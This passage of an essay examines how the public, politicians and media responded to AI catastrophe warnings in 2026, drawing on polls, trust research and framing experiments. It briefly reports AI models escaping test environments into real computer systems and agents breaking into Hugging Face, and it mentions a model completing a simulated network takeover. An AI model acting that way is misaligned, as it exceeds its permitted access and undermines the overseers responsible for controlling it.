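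Researchers can test parts of it, though. In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) had 154 people, most in their early twenties, pass messages along chains about either nuclear energy or food additives. The first person in each chain read four articles that together gave a balanced account of the subject, then wrote a message for the next person, who read it and wrote another. Messages about nuclear energy, the more dreaded subject, grew more negative along the chain. Messages about additives showed no clear trend, but the difference between the two trends was not statistically significant. Over the whole chain, 74 per cent of the statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65 per cent of those about additives.

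Halfway along, each chain split in two, and one of the two people in sixth place also read the original articles. Those who read the articles distorted the message they had received much less than those who did not (20 per cent of statements, against 61 per cent), but what they wrote was not reliably more positive. The experiment had only seven chains per subject, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

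Loss of control of AI is probably a dreaded subject, so messages about it may drift in the same way. The story of GPT-4 and the hired worker certainly lost its reassuring details as people retold it. But unlike participants in the experiment, people who repost a message on X pass on the original wording, and only the commentary changes.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On the evening of Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic, a leading AI company. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In the first of seven posts, which *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that they were racing to build AI that could improve itself and "gambling with our lives".

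Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, replied within hours that Coxon was correct, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

Members of Congress responded on Wednesday 9 September. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Axios quotes Democratic Senator Chris Murphy on a "blind race to build a death machine first". It also quotes Republican Senator Ted Cruz, who called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. The warning had 142 million views about a day and a half after the resignation.

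By Sunday 13 September it had 169 million, according to paddo. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" and published a plan under which the company would keep building. President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on Monday 14 September. Two days later, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quoted another Democratic senator, Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules.

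X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so these view counts include people who scrolled past and may count the same person more than once. The Associated Press report that Fortune carried gave the overnight figure as more than 100 million "people", which is probably too high.

The reaction in Congress was also less of a change of mind than it looked. Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, and Representative Ted Lieu was renewing an earlier push for an AI "kill switch". The warning gave them an occasion to repeat their proposals to an audience. Cruz's reaction is more interesting because he is one of the loudest supporters of beating China at AI and had less reason to agree.

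### Why company heads had drawn less attention

Axios points out that Amodei and others had issued similar warnings for years. Coxon mainly added his resignation. Kasperson and colleagues listed an official resigning "in conscience" among the events likely to alarm the public. People take it to mean that those in charge are hiding the risks and can't be trusted. The researchers also expected an independent scientist to be more believable than a nuclear company's press release. A chief executive who warns of catastrophe is in a more awkward position, since listeners can ask why he is building what he warns about, and some suspect him of using fear as marketing.

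Two current employees also backed Coxon up almost at once, and people tend to believe a statement more when they hear it from several sources. The company usually then denies everything, and the story becomes one person's word against another's, but Amodei's reply prevented that.

But an earlier resignation suggests that these reasons are not enough. Jan Leike, a much more senior safety researcher, left OpenAI in 2024 and publicly criticised its priorities. By paddo's count, Coxon's posts had 28 times as many views as Leike's, which would put Leike's at around six million. Leike was also an insider who gave up his job over safety, so most of the difference must have come from something else.

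Timing is the most likely explanation for the different responses to Coxon's and Leike's warnings. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Coxon's readers could connect his September warning with these recent incidents, while Leike's readers had none to connect with his. The midterm elections were also eight weeks away, and politicians were looking for issues. Coxon's wording may have helped, and so may changes in how X promotes posts. This is a judgement from two cases, and there is no way to test what would have happened in September without the summer's incidents.

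### What the news covers

Newspapers and broadcasters carried the warning to people who never use X. Kasperson and colleagues note that news media give disproportionate space to rare and dramatic dangers, and that people's estimates of the leading causes of death are related to how much coverage each receives. Yet older counts of AI coverage found that most of it was not about catastrophe.

*An Industry-Led Debate* (J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, 2018) examined 760 articles about AI from British news outlets. Nearly 60 per cent were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources that journalists cited came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Ching-Hua Chuan and colleagues, 2019) found that journalists at American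 newspapers discussed AI's benefits more often than its risks between 2009 and 2018, but were more specific about the risks.

Only one of the older studies, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz (2017), looked specifically at loss of control. They analysed 30 years of *New York Times* articles. The coverage was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, but worries about losing control of AI grew in the later years, along with worries about ethics and work.

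These counts all end before ChatGPT's release, so they don't cover how journalists in 2026 divided their attention between catastrophe, present harms and benefits. Axios described a backlash that had centred on jobs, fake videos, power bills and data centres before "horror stories about rogue or ruinous AI" spread from X to the mainstream press. This is one outlet's impression, and Axios was itself among the outlets spreading the story.

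Journalists were also quoting different people, at least that week. The Fortune report quotes Coxon, Sanders and the United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, who wanted "cast-iron guarantees" of safety. All three urge caution. The report mentions sceptics in one sentence, without naming them, and doesn't explain why a researcher might disagree with Coxon. Neither company responded in time. Brennen and his colleagues worried that journalists relied too heavily on industry, but here the most alarming warnings also came from industry.

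### Whether public concern changed

Judging whether the warning changed anyone's mind requires polls that asked the same question before and after 8 September. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) has the shortest gap between polls, comparing a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults from 17 to 20 September with one from August. Quinnipiac University Poll and Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling project, each repeated a question too, but after longer gaps.

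| Answer | Pollster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is having a negative impact on society | Reuters/Ipsos | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac University Poll | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| There should be more regulation of AI | Navigator Research | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October 2026) |

Reuters presented the three-point rise as a new high, which is true of a question that dates only from March. But the September poll had a margin of error of three points, and if August's was the same, the margin for the difference between them is

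√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

A change of three points could therefore be chance. Even if it is real, it is small, given that 69 per cent of respondents said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development. If the whole increase came from that group, a net change of about one in 23 of them would account for it. Concern could have grown further, since half of the respondents were unsure about AI's impact or did not answer.

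The questions in the table are also a poor match for what Coxon warned about. Someone could become terrified of superintelligence in 2030 and still think that AI is doing society no harm today. YouGov has asked a more relevant question, and in November 2023 it found that 43 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth" (YouGov, 2023). Concern among liberals has risen a great deal since then, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. But that comparison covers nearly three years, so it can't show whether concern changed in one week of September.

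AI may have become a higher public priority over the year, but no repeated survey question shows that the warning in September made it one. Navigator Research found that Americans increasingly wanted the president and Congress to prioritize AI, though they ranked it behind inflation and the economy. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reports that the share of Americans naming inflation as their top issue reached a record in early October.

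In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The August poll came after the break-in, so the difference between August and September leaves out its immediate effect. Quinnipiac's comparison covers both events and shows no increase. In June, before either event, 65 per cent of Americans already thought that AI was advancing too quickly, according to YouGov (2026). In late September, 64 per cent told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast. The two questions are not identical, but the answers show no sign of a jump.

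Even a small rise in September could have had other causes. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27 per cent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Heads of AI companies were also asking for a slowdown in the same weeks. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* refers to "a series of warnings" that week rather than one man's warning, and respondents can't have distinguished between them either.

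The warning seems to have changed what politicians talked about much more than what the public thought. Many of those who shared it were probably worried already. A warning may also take more than a week to change people's views, and polls taken within a week would miss that change.

### What party leaders tell their supporters

Few voters have time to study AI policy, so many rely on signals from politicians they already trust, which political scientists call cues. It is hard to show that voters follow these cues, because politicians also follow voters, and both may react to the same news.

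In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope got round this with an experiment. They told some Republicans that Donald Trump supported a conservative policy, told others that he supported a liberal one, and told a third group nothing about his views. On average, Republicans moved towards whichever position they were told was his. Those who knew less about politics were among the most likely to follow. Political cues should therefore sway opinion on AI easily, since few people have a settled view of how to regulate it.

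On 14 September, Trump called AI risks a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). *Trump and AI* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters online over the next two days. Asked what they prioritised in AI, 73 per cent of Republicans chose safety and 10 per cent were not sure, so few chose innovation. Democrats were only seven points more likely to choose safety. Trump's remark had evidently not convinced most Republicans that there was nothing to worry about.

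They also seemed unsure what to think of Trump's AI policy. Seventy-seven per cent approved of his work as president, but only 40 per cent approved of his handling of AI, and 42 per cent were unsure. People can't follow a cue they haven't heard or don't understand, and two days is a short time for a remark to spread.

Later figures fit the idea of a cue better. In YouGov's poll from May and June, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans said that AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of five points. When AP-NORC asked a similar question in late September, the gap was 22 points (76 against 54 per cent). The national figure hardly moved because the parties went in opposite directions. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious".

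We would expect this if Republicans had listened to Trump and Democrats had reacted against him. Kasperson and colleagues also expected views to polarise when a risk becomes a central issue in a political campaign. But two pollsters using different samples and wording can find different party gaps even if nobody has changed their mind, and this may explain part of the 12-point difference among Republicans. The parties remained much closer on regulation. In October, Navigator Research found that 61 per cent of Republicans and 74 per cent of Democrats wanted more of it.

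Part of the divide also predates the "hoax" remark. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI might end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61 and 44 per cent, according to YouGov. Nearly all the change was among liberals, who may have followed politicians such as Sanders, or come to distrust AI because they associated AI companies with Trump. However, a study by Travis M., published on Clearer Thinking in April 2026, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. People of all parties may worry about AI in general, mostly about scams and misinformation, but still disagree about whether it could end humanity.

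Trump's position then shifted. He announced an AI task force in October, and in early November he said, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). If Republicans were following him, their concern or support for regulation should have risen afterwards. The polls that break down opinion by party all predate that remark, so they can't show whether this happened.

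Any effect would be hard to find anyway, because the new cue was so mixed. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026), Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". A loyal Republican could have taken the speech as a reason to support guardrails or to oppose them.

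## Whether people trust those who warn them

A politician's cue sways only the voters who trust that politician, and warnings about AI work in much the same way. Hardly anyone can test a model, so most people have to decide whether to believe those who call it dangerous. Many of those who give these warnings build AI for a living.

### Competence and good intentions

To trust a warning, people must judge that the person giving it is competent and means well. Eiser and White (2005), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, give the example of patients, who trust doctors who seem to know their job, share the patient's concerns and say what they think. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* explains that psychologists often divide good intentions into benevolence (caring about the other person's interests) and integrity (being honest).

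People who disbelieve the head of an AI company probably doubt his motives more than his knowledge, since he knows more about the company's models than almost anybody outside it. A worried neighbour has no commercial motive but may not understand the subject. Jacob Coxon was more credible than most in both knowledge and motive, because he had helped to train AI models and had given up his job.

Trust is easier to lose than to win. Slovic (1993) gives several reasons for this in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*. An accident or a lie happens at a definite moment and makes the news, while years of safe operation don't. People also give bad events more weight and believe bad news more readily than good. Distrust then reinforces itself, because people avoid those they distrust and assume the worst about whatever they do next. Slovic asked 103 students how 45 invented news items about a nuclear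 plant would affect their trust in its managers, and the bad news had far more effect than the good. The only good news with a large effect was that local people had gained the legal power to shut the plant down.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same imbalance when they asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) found that both the news and people's existing trust in the nuclear or food industry mattered. An industry that people already distrust may therefore get little credit for good news.

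People who give warnings are at a disadvantage because false alarms are visible to everyone and disasters prevented by heeding a warning are not.

### Company leaders, scientists and government

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 45 per cent of Americans said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29 per cent had "not so much" and 3 per cent had a lot. *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026) reports that most voters don't trust these leaders to make decisions in society's best interests, which suggests that much of the distrust concerns their intentions. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) describes surveys on both sides of the Atlantic in which people distrust both the technology and the executives who promote it.

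Americans trust scientists much more than technology leaders. *Americans' confidence in scientists* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public interest, down from 87 per cent in April 2020. Republicans (65 per cent) had less confidence than Democrats (90 per cent). *Key finding* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that when Pew asked about technology leaders in November 2026, the figure was 33 per cent, the lowest for any group in the survey.

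The government cannot serve as the trusted voice instead. Elected officials rank below scientists in Pew's surveys, and in September 2025 only 17 per cent of Americans told Pew they trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time. That is a stricter test than having "a fair amount of confidence" in scientists, as 77 per cent do, so the gap between the two figures exaggerates the difference in trust.

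Nobody knows how much of the 77 per cent trust in scientists would extend to AI scientists, so it is unclear whether they should be the ones to give the warnings. People who hear the word "scientist" may think of a medical researcher at a university, and many leading AI scientists work for the companies that the public distrusts.

Many people who distrust the leaders of AI companies still worry about AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73 per cent were concerned about human survival and 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders, so at least 47 per cent (73 + 74 − 100) held both views. Company heads both warn of the danger and manage it, so people who think they are dishonest may dismiss their warnings as a sales pitch, but may also be more afraid of AI because dishonest people are in charge of it.

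### The charge of fear-based marketing

Critics of the AI companies say that their warnings are a form of advertising. The linguist Emily Bender calls them part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). In her view, talk of a system that might destroy humanity makes the product sound powerful and draws attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. (Whether warnings really do distract people is something experiments can test.)

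Shannon Vallor argues that when companies describe AI as almost supernaturally dangerous, people feel powerless and look to those same companies for protection. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published an argument that the story of dangerous AI helps companies avoid regulation. Other critics instead accuse the companies of inviting rules that only large firms could afford to follow.

Quanta Magazine compares the warnings in a system card to the list of side effects in a drug advertisement. They read as if the law required them, but companies began publishing system cards voluntarily.

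The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, calls AI companies' warnings about their own products "doom trolling". He imagines Ford warning in a slick report that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if AI companies believe their products could cause widespread harm, they should stop work at once and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't believe it, they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" for the benefit of shareholders.

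A third possibility, roughly Anthropic's own position, is that the danger is real, others will build the technology anyway, and it is better to have careful companies at the front. This may be wrong, and it is convenient for Anthropic, but a person can sincerely believe it. The Ford comparison leaves it out because Ford could end the danger from its trucks by not making them, whereas if one AI company stopped, the others would continue. People would also want Ford to tell them if its trucks were likely to catch fire. Carmakers issue recalls to give such warnings, and people don't mistake them for advertising.

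One of Newport's readers brings up the fossil fuel companies of the 1970s, which knew their product was dangerous and worked hard to hide it. Their example is a reason for caution about dismissing a company's warning as cynical, since a cynical company may keep quiet about the danger instead.

The charge also confuses whether a warning is true with whether the company profits from it. A burglar alarm firm that tells you about break-ins in your street wants to sell you an alarm, but the break-ins may still have happened. Finding out whether the AI companies' warnings were true requires looking at what happened afterwards.

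### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage of text for several fairly convincing paragraphs. OpenAI published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. The press called the model "too dangerous to release", although OpenAI had described the decision as an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

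OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two young researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full-size model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI's 2019 warning was too gloomy about GPT-2 but more accurate about language models in general. In 2024, OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert propaganda campaigns that were using its much stronger models, partly to write posts and comments. None had reached much of an audience, so the danger had arrived, but in a milder form than many people had feared.

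The evidence for a marketing motive is mixed. OpenAI was a non-profit with no product on sale when it made the announcement. A month later it set up a profit-making arm, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. The publicity may have helped OpenAI, but that doesn't establish why it held the model back.

### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not make the model generally available. The company had found the model so good at discovering and exploiting software vulnerabilities that it gave access only to partners, who could use it to find and repair flaws. Anthropic said Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman called the decision a "terrifying warning sign". Anthropic's Dario Amodei was also one of the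 researchers behind GPT-2.

Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, answered that little of this was new. Researchers had worried about language models and hacking since at least 2024, and an earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had already found more than 500 such flaws. Mythos scored 83.1 per cent on a well-known cybersecurity test, up from 66.6 per cent for Opus 4.6, and Newport considered this solid, incremental progress. He also cited a security researcher who noted that the attack on the Firefox browser worked only with some common protections switched off.

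The test scores can look more alarming as failure rates. Mythos failed 16.9 per cent of the test, about half the 33.4 per cent that Opus 4.6 failed. A gain of a few points near the top of a scale can be a large improvement, though a benchmark can't measure how much more damage a model could do outside the test.

Newport's other main argument was that small, cheap models could find the same flaws. He cited the head of Hugging Face and an experiment by the security expert Stanislav Fort in which all eight models tested found a flaw that Anthropic had publicised. A reader objected that both reports referred to the same work, by Fort's company Aisle. Aisle had shown the models the faulty piece of code, often with a hint about what to look for, while Mythos had to find such flaws in whole programs, which is much harder.

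Aisle replied that cheap models could search everything. That would work only if they didn't also flag thousands of harmless pieces of code. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, similarly criticised Anthropic for not saying how often Mythos raised false alarms or how it compared with older security tools. Her criticism was fair, and it applies equally to the experiment meant to debunk the announcement.

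Evidence from outside Anthropic mostly supported the warning. In tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated takeover of a company's network from start to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, so Mythos might have failed against a real one. In Firefox, Mythos found roughly ten times as many security flaws as Opus 4.6 had. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in involved a different company's models, but it made the general claim that AI could attack real systems hard to dismiss as publicity.

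No one can observe how much harm the restriction prevented, because the result would look the same whether the partners repaired the flaws in time or the flaws never mattered.

OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in April 2026 warned mainly about people misusing AI, rather than about systems that nobody can stop. These cases give some idea of how honest and accurate companies are about danger, but a company that is right about hackers could still be wrong about losing control of AI.

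### How much a warning should count

A listener who suspects a company's motives can weigh its warning as evidence instead of simply believing or ignoring it. The weight it deserves depends on how much more likely the company would be to give the warning if the danger were real than if it weren't. The same test applies to a fear that comes from films.

In an invented example, a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a technology is dangerous. That is like picking one at random from 1,000 technologies, of which 100 are dangerous and 900 safe. A company that profits from sounding important would warn about 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 60 per cent of the safe ones. That makes 90 true warnings and 540 false ones, so after hearing one, the listener should put the chance of danger at

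90 ÷ (90 + 540) ≈ 14%

An independent source is more reserved. It would warn about only half of the dangerous technologies, but also about only 5 per cent of the safe ones, which makes 50 true warnings and 45 false ones:

50 ÷ (50 + 45) ≈ 53%

Although the independent source misses half of the real dangers, its warning deserves far more weight than the company's because it rarely raises a false alarm. The company's warning is still weak evidence of danger. A listener who concludes from it that the technology must be safe has made a mistake, unless the company would be *less* likely to warn about a real danger than an imaginary one.

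This company's silence is also evidence. It would stay quiet about 10 of the dangerous technologies and 360 of the safe ones, so if it said nothing, the chance of danger would fall to 10 ÷ 370, or just under 3 per cent. When a firm that often raises the alarm calls something harmless, that is fairly reassuring, provided the firm isn't hiding anything.

Real listeners don't have numbers like these. Critics and defenders of the companies are in effect arguing about the 60 per cent figure, which nobody has measured.

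### Replies to the charge

A common reply to the critics is that the warnings are older than the companies. Turing and Wiener wrote about losing control of machines decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* describes an online community around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that was discussing dangerous AI in the early 2010s. So the companies did not invent the fear to sell chatbots, but they could still be exploiting it in their advertising, even though it is old and sincere.

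People with no product to sell give the same warning, and that is stronger evidence. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers, and Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, is a university professor. In the invented example, a second source would raise the chance of danger from 53 to about 92 per cent if it had reached its view independently, but would leave it at 53 if it was repeating the first. AI researchers read the same papers and talk to one another, so their warnings are weaker evidence than the same number of independent warnings would be. Academics can also gain attention and funding from a frightening forecast. Many of them are not alarmed, and the academic experts in the German survey tended to doubt that people would lose control of AI within ten years.

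Defenders of the companies also point out that holding back a product costs money, so a company that must give up sales to warn will seldom do so for show. Suppose this cost cuts the share of safe technologies the company warns about from 60 to 20 per cent. False warnings would then fall from 540 to 180, and a listener who hears a warning should put the chance that the technology is dangerous at 90 ÷ 270, or 33 per cent, rather than 14.

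By this reasoning, the restriction on Mythos deserves more weight than a speech about extinction would. How much more depends on what Anthropic gave up, which is hard to work out. Demand was growing so fast that the company was short of computing power, so it may not have been able to serve a large new model to everyone anyway. It also announced the partnership on a website that looked much like a product launch. People would have suspected marketing much less if Anthropic had left the announcement to the British institute.

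Amodei replied in August 2026, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted. He agreed that the public has a negative view of AI but didn't think that warnings were the main cause. He wrote that ordinary people have distrusted companies, governments and the technology industry for decades. In his view, they suspect a new scheme to "screw them over", and a cheerful advertising campaign won't change that. He thought most people now find it deceptive to say that AI will cure cancer. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote, and he accepted that AI companies had yet to deliver on their big promises.

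Amodei is surely right that results persuade people better than slogans do. But curing cancer would mostly prove that a company is competent, and people seem to doubt its intentions. A firm could cure cancer and still conceal that it had lost control of a system. If Slovic was right that trust is easier to lose than to gain, exposing one such cover-up could undo years of good results.

### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

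People who warn about AI may fear that nobody will listen to an expert who says "I don't know", which gives them a reason to sound certain. Most of the evidence suggests that this fear is exaggerated.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text containing a number, such as an official estimate that 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were unemployed. Some read only the number. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence which said that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they trusted the number and the people who wrote the report:

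| Text | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number with a vague sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no reliable difference to people's trust in the number or in its writers. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by a full point and trust in the writers by about a third of a point, though in the second experiment trust in the writers did not fall.

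A warning about AI concerns the future, unlike unemployment, which statisticians can count. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, studied figures a little closer to such a warning. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, they told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17 per cent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 per cent did not lower trust in the source, but a vague statement of uncertainty could. In a second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, ranges did little harm to trust even when the figures were forecasts of deaths.

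Later reviews support the main result. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Individually, 23 of the studies found no effect. Most used made-up communicators, so they provide little evidence about a company head whom the audience already dislikes.

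The type of uncertainty a warning admits may affect how much people trust it. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that admitting gaps in knowledge made a message very slightly more credible, by 0.09 standard deviations, while saying that there was no consensus had a small negative effect (−0.12). AI experts disagree widely about losing control, so an honest warning has to acknowledge that disagreement, which may slightly weaken it.

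In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) found that admitting uncertainty made people trust a message less when the evidence fitted what they already believed, and more when it didn't. A campaigner who speaks with complete certainty may therefore please supporters but put off the doubters she most needs to convince.

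Admitting uncertainty may also help preserve trust if a claim later proves wrong. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes an experiment in which people learned that a COVID-19 vaccine worked less well than a government representative had told them. Their trust fell, but it fell less if the representative had admitted uncertainty at the start. Like the representative who sounded sure, someone who gives a date for an AI catastrophe risks losing more trust if the prediction is wrong.

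For a warning about AI, then, "my estimate is between 2 and 20 per cent" is probably better than "nobody can rule it out", provided the range is honest. The ranges in these experiments came from data, but a range for AI catastrophe is somebody's judgement, and putting figures on it can make it look more scientific than it is. People also tend to drop hedges when they repeat a warning, as they did with OpenAI's in 2019.

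### Trust that people can check

Kerr and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the speaker, from trust, which the listener gives. Either can easily exist without the other. If an advertising campaign raised trust in the leaders of AI companies from 24 to 60 per cent without changing how those leaders behave, the public would be no safer, and might be less safe, because people who trust a company have less reason to check on it. For this reason, the philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that the aim should be well-placed trust rather than simply more trust.

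Misplaced distrust also does harm. An AI company's engineers will probably be the first to notice when one of its systems stops following instructions, but people who have decided that every warning from an AI company is marketing will ignore a true one.

Independent checks on what a company says can ease some of this difficulty. An outside tester with access to the models can confirm or contradict the company's warnings and reassurances, whatever the chief executive's motives. In Slovic's study, the only good news that greatly raised trust was that outsiders had the power to close the plant. Americans seem to want something similar for AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent distrusted company leaders and 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards, so at least 60 per cent of adults held both views.

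## What experiments show about the effect of messages

Critics such as Emily Bender say that talk of an AI apocalypse draws attention away from the harm AI does now. This is partly a claim about how people react to what they read, so researchers can test that part without knowing why AI companies issue warnings. They have also tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions, and which warnings people find most persuasive.

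### The distraction hypothesis

The distraction hypothesis holds that warnings of catastrophe make people less concerned about AI's present harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation. As examples of this complaint, *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and critics in the *Washington Post* who objected to an obsession with "one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others".

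*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested for such distraction in 10,800 people. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone. One group read five items about catastrophe, another five about present dangers, and a third five about benefits, while a control group read nothing.

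Participants then rated various harms that AI might cause. In the February 2024 study, 3,000 Americans rated how capable AI was of causing each harm. In May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons rated how likely each harm was within ten years and, separately, how great its impact would be. In June, 4,800 Americans rated capability, likelihood and impact.

The catastrophe headlines worked as warnings. On a five-point scale, they raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June. If the distraction hypothesis were right, ratings of present harms should have fallen at the same time. Compared with the control group, they changed as follows:

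| Rating of present harms | Scale | Earlier study | June study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1–5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1–10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen | 1–10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Five of the six changes are increases, though only the +0.18 was statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. They had registered 69 predictions in advance. With that many tests and the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance would produce three or four "significant" results even if the headlines had no effect.

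The fall of 0.42 is the one result that fits the distraction hypothesis. It narrowly missed significance after the adjustment (p = 0.051, where the threshold is 0.05), and it would be a mistake to treat a result that close as nothing. The June study, which was larger and which the researchers designed partly to check the earlier ones, did not repeat it. Its published p-value implies a standard error of about 0.146, which gives a 95 per cent range for the change in perceived impact of

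0.11 ± 1.96 × 0.146, or −0.18 to +0.40

The June study therefore suggests that a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely, and the same calculation gives a similar limit for the other two ratings. The May study may still have differed in a way that affected its results, since half its participants were British and each person rated only one present harm rather than all of them.

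These experiments make it hard to argue that reading about extinction makes people less concerned about biased algorithms. But they measured concern, while critics worry mostly about attention, which is more limited. A reader can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but coverage of one can take front-page space from the other. In February, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the dangers and invited them to sign a petition for responsible AI development. Those measures are closer to attention and action, but the researchers based their conclusion on the ratings.

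Experiments on individuals also cannot show what happens in a ministry or a research fund. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can overlook documented harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the claim that discussing extinction draws political attention away from present harms. It finds the claim largely unsupported, because attention to present harms held steady or grew while people were discussing extinction. This is somewhat reassuring, though present harms might have received even more attention otherwise.

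In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

### What framing can change

Framing means presenting a subject so that some aspects stand out more than others. A writer can do it without stating anything false. For example, an article about AI in hospitals might focus on faster diagnosis or on a machine's mistakes, and a reader asked for an opinion a minute later will probably give more weight to whichever it covered.

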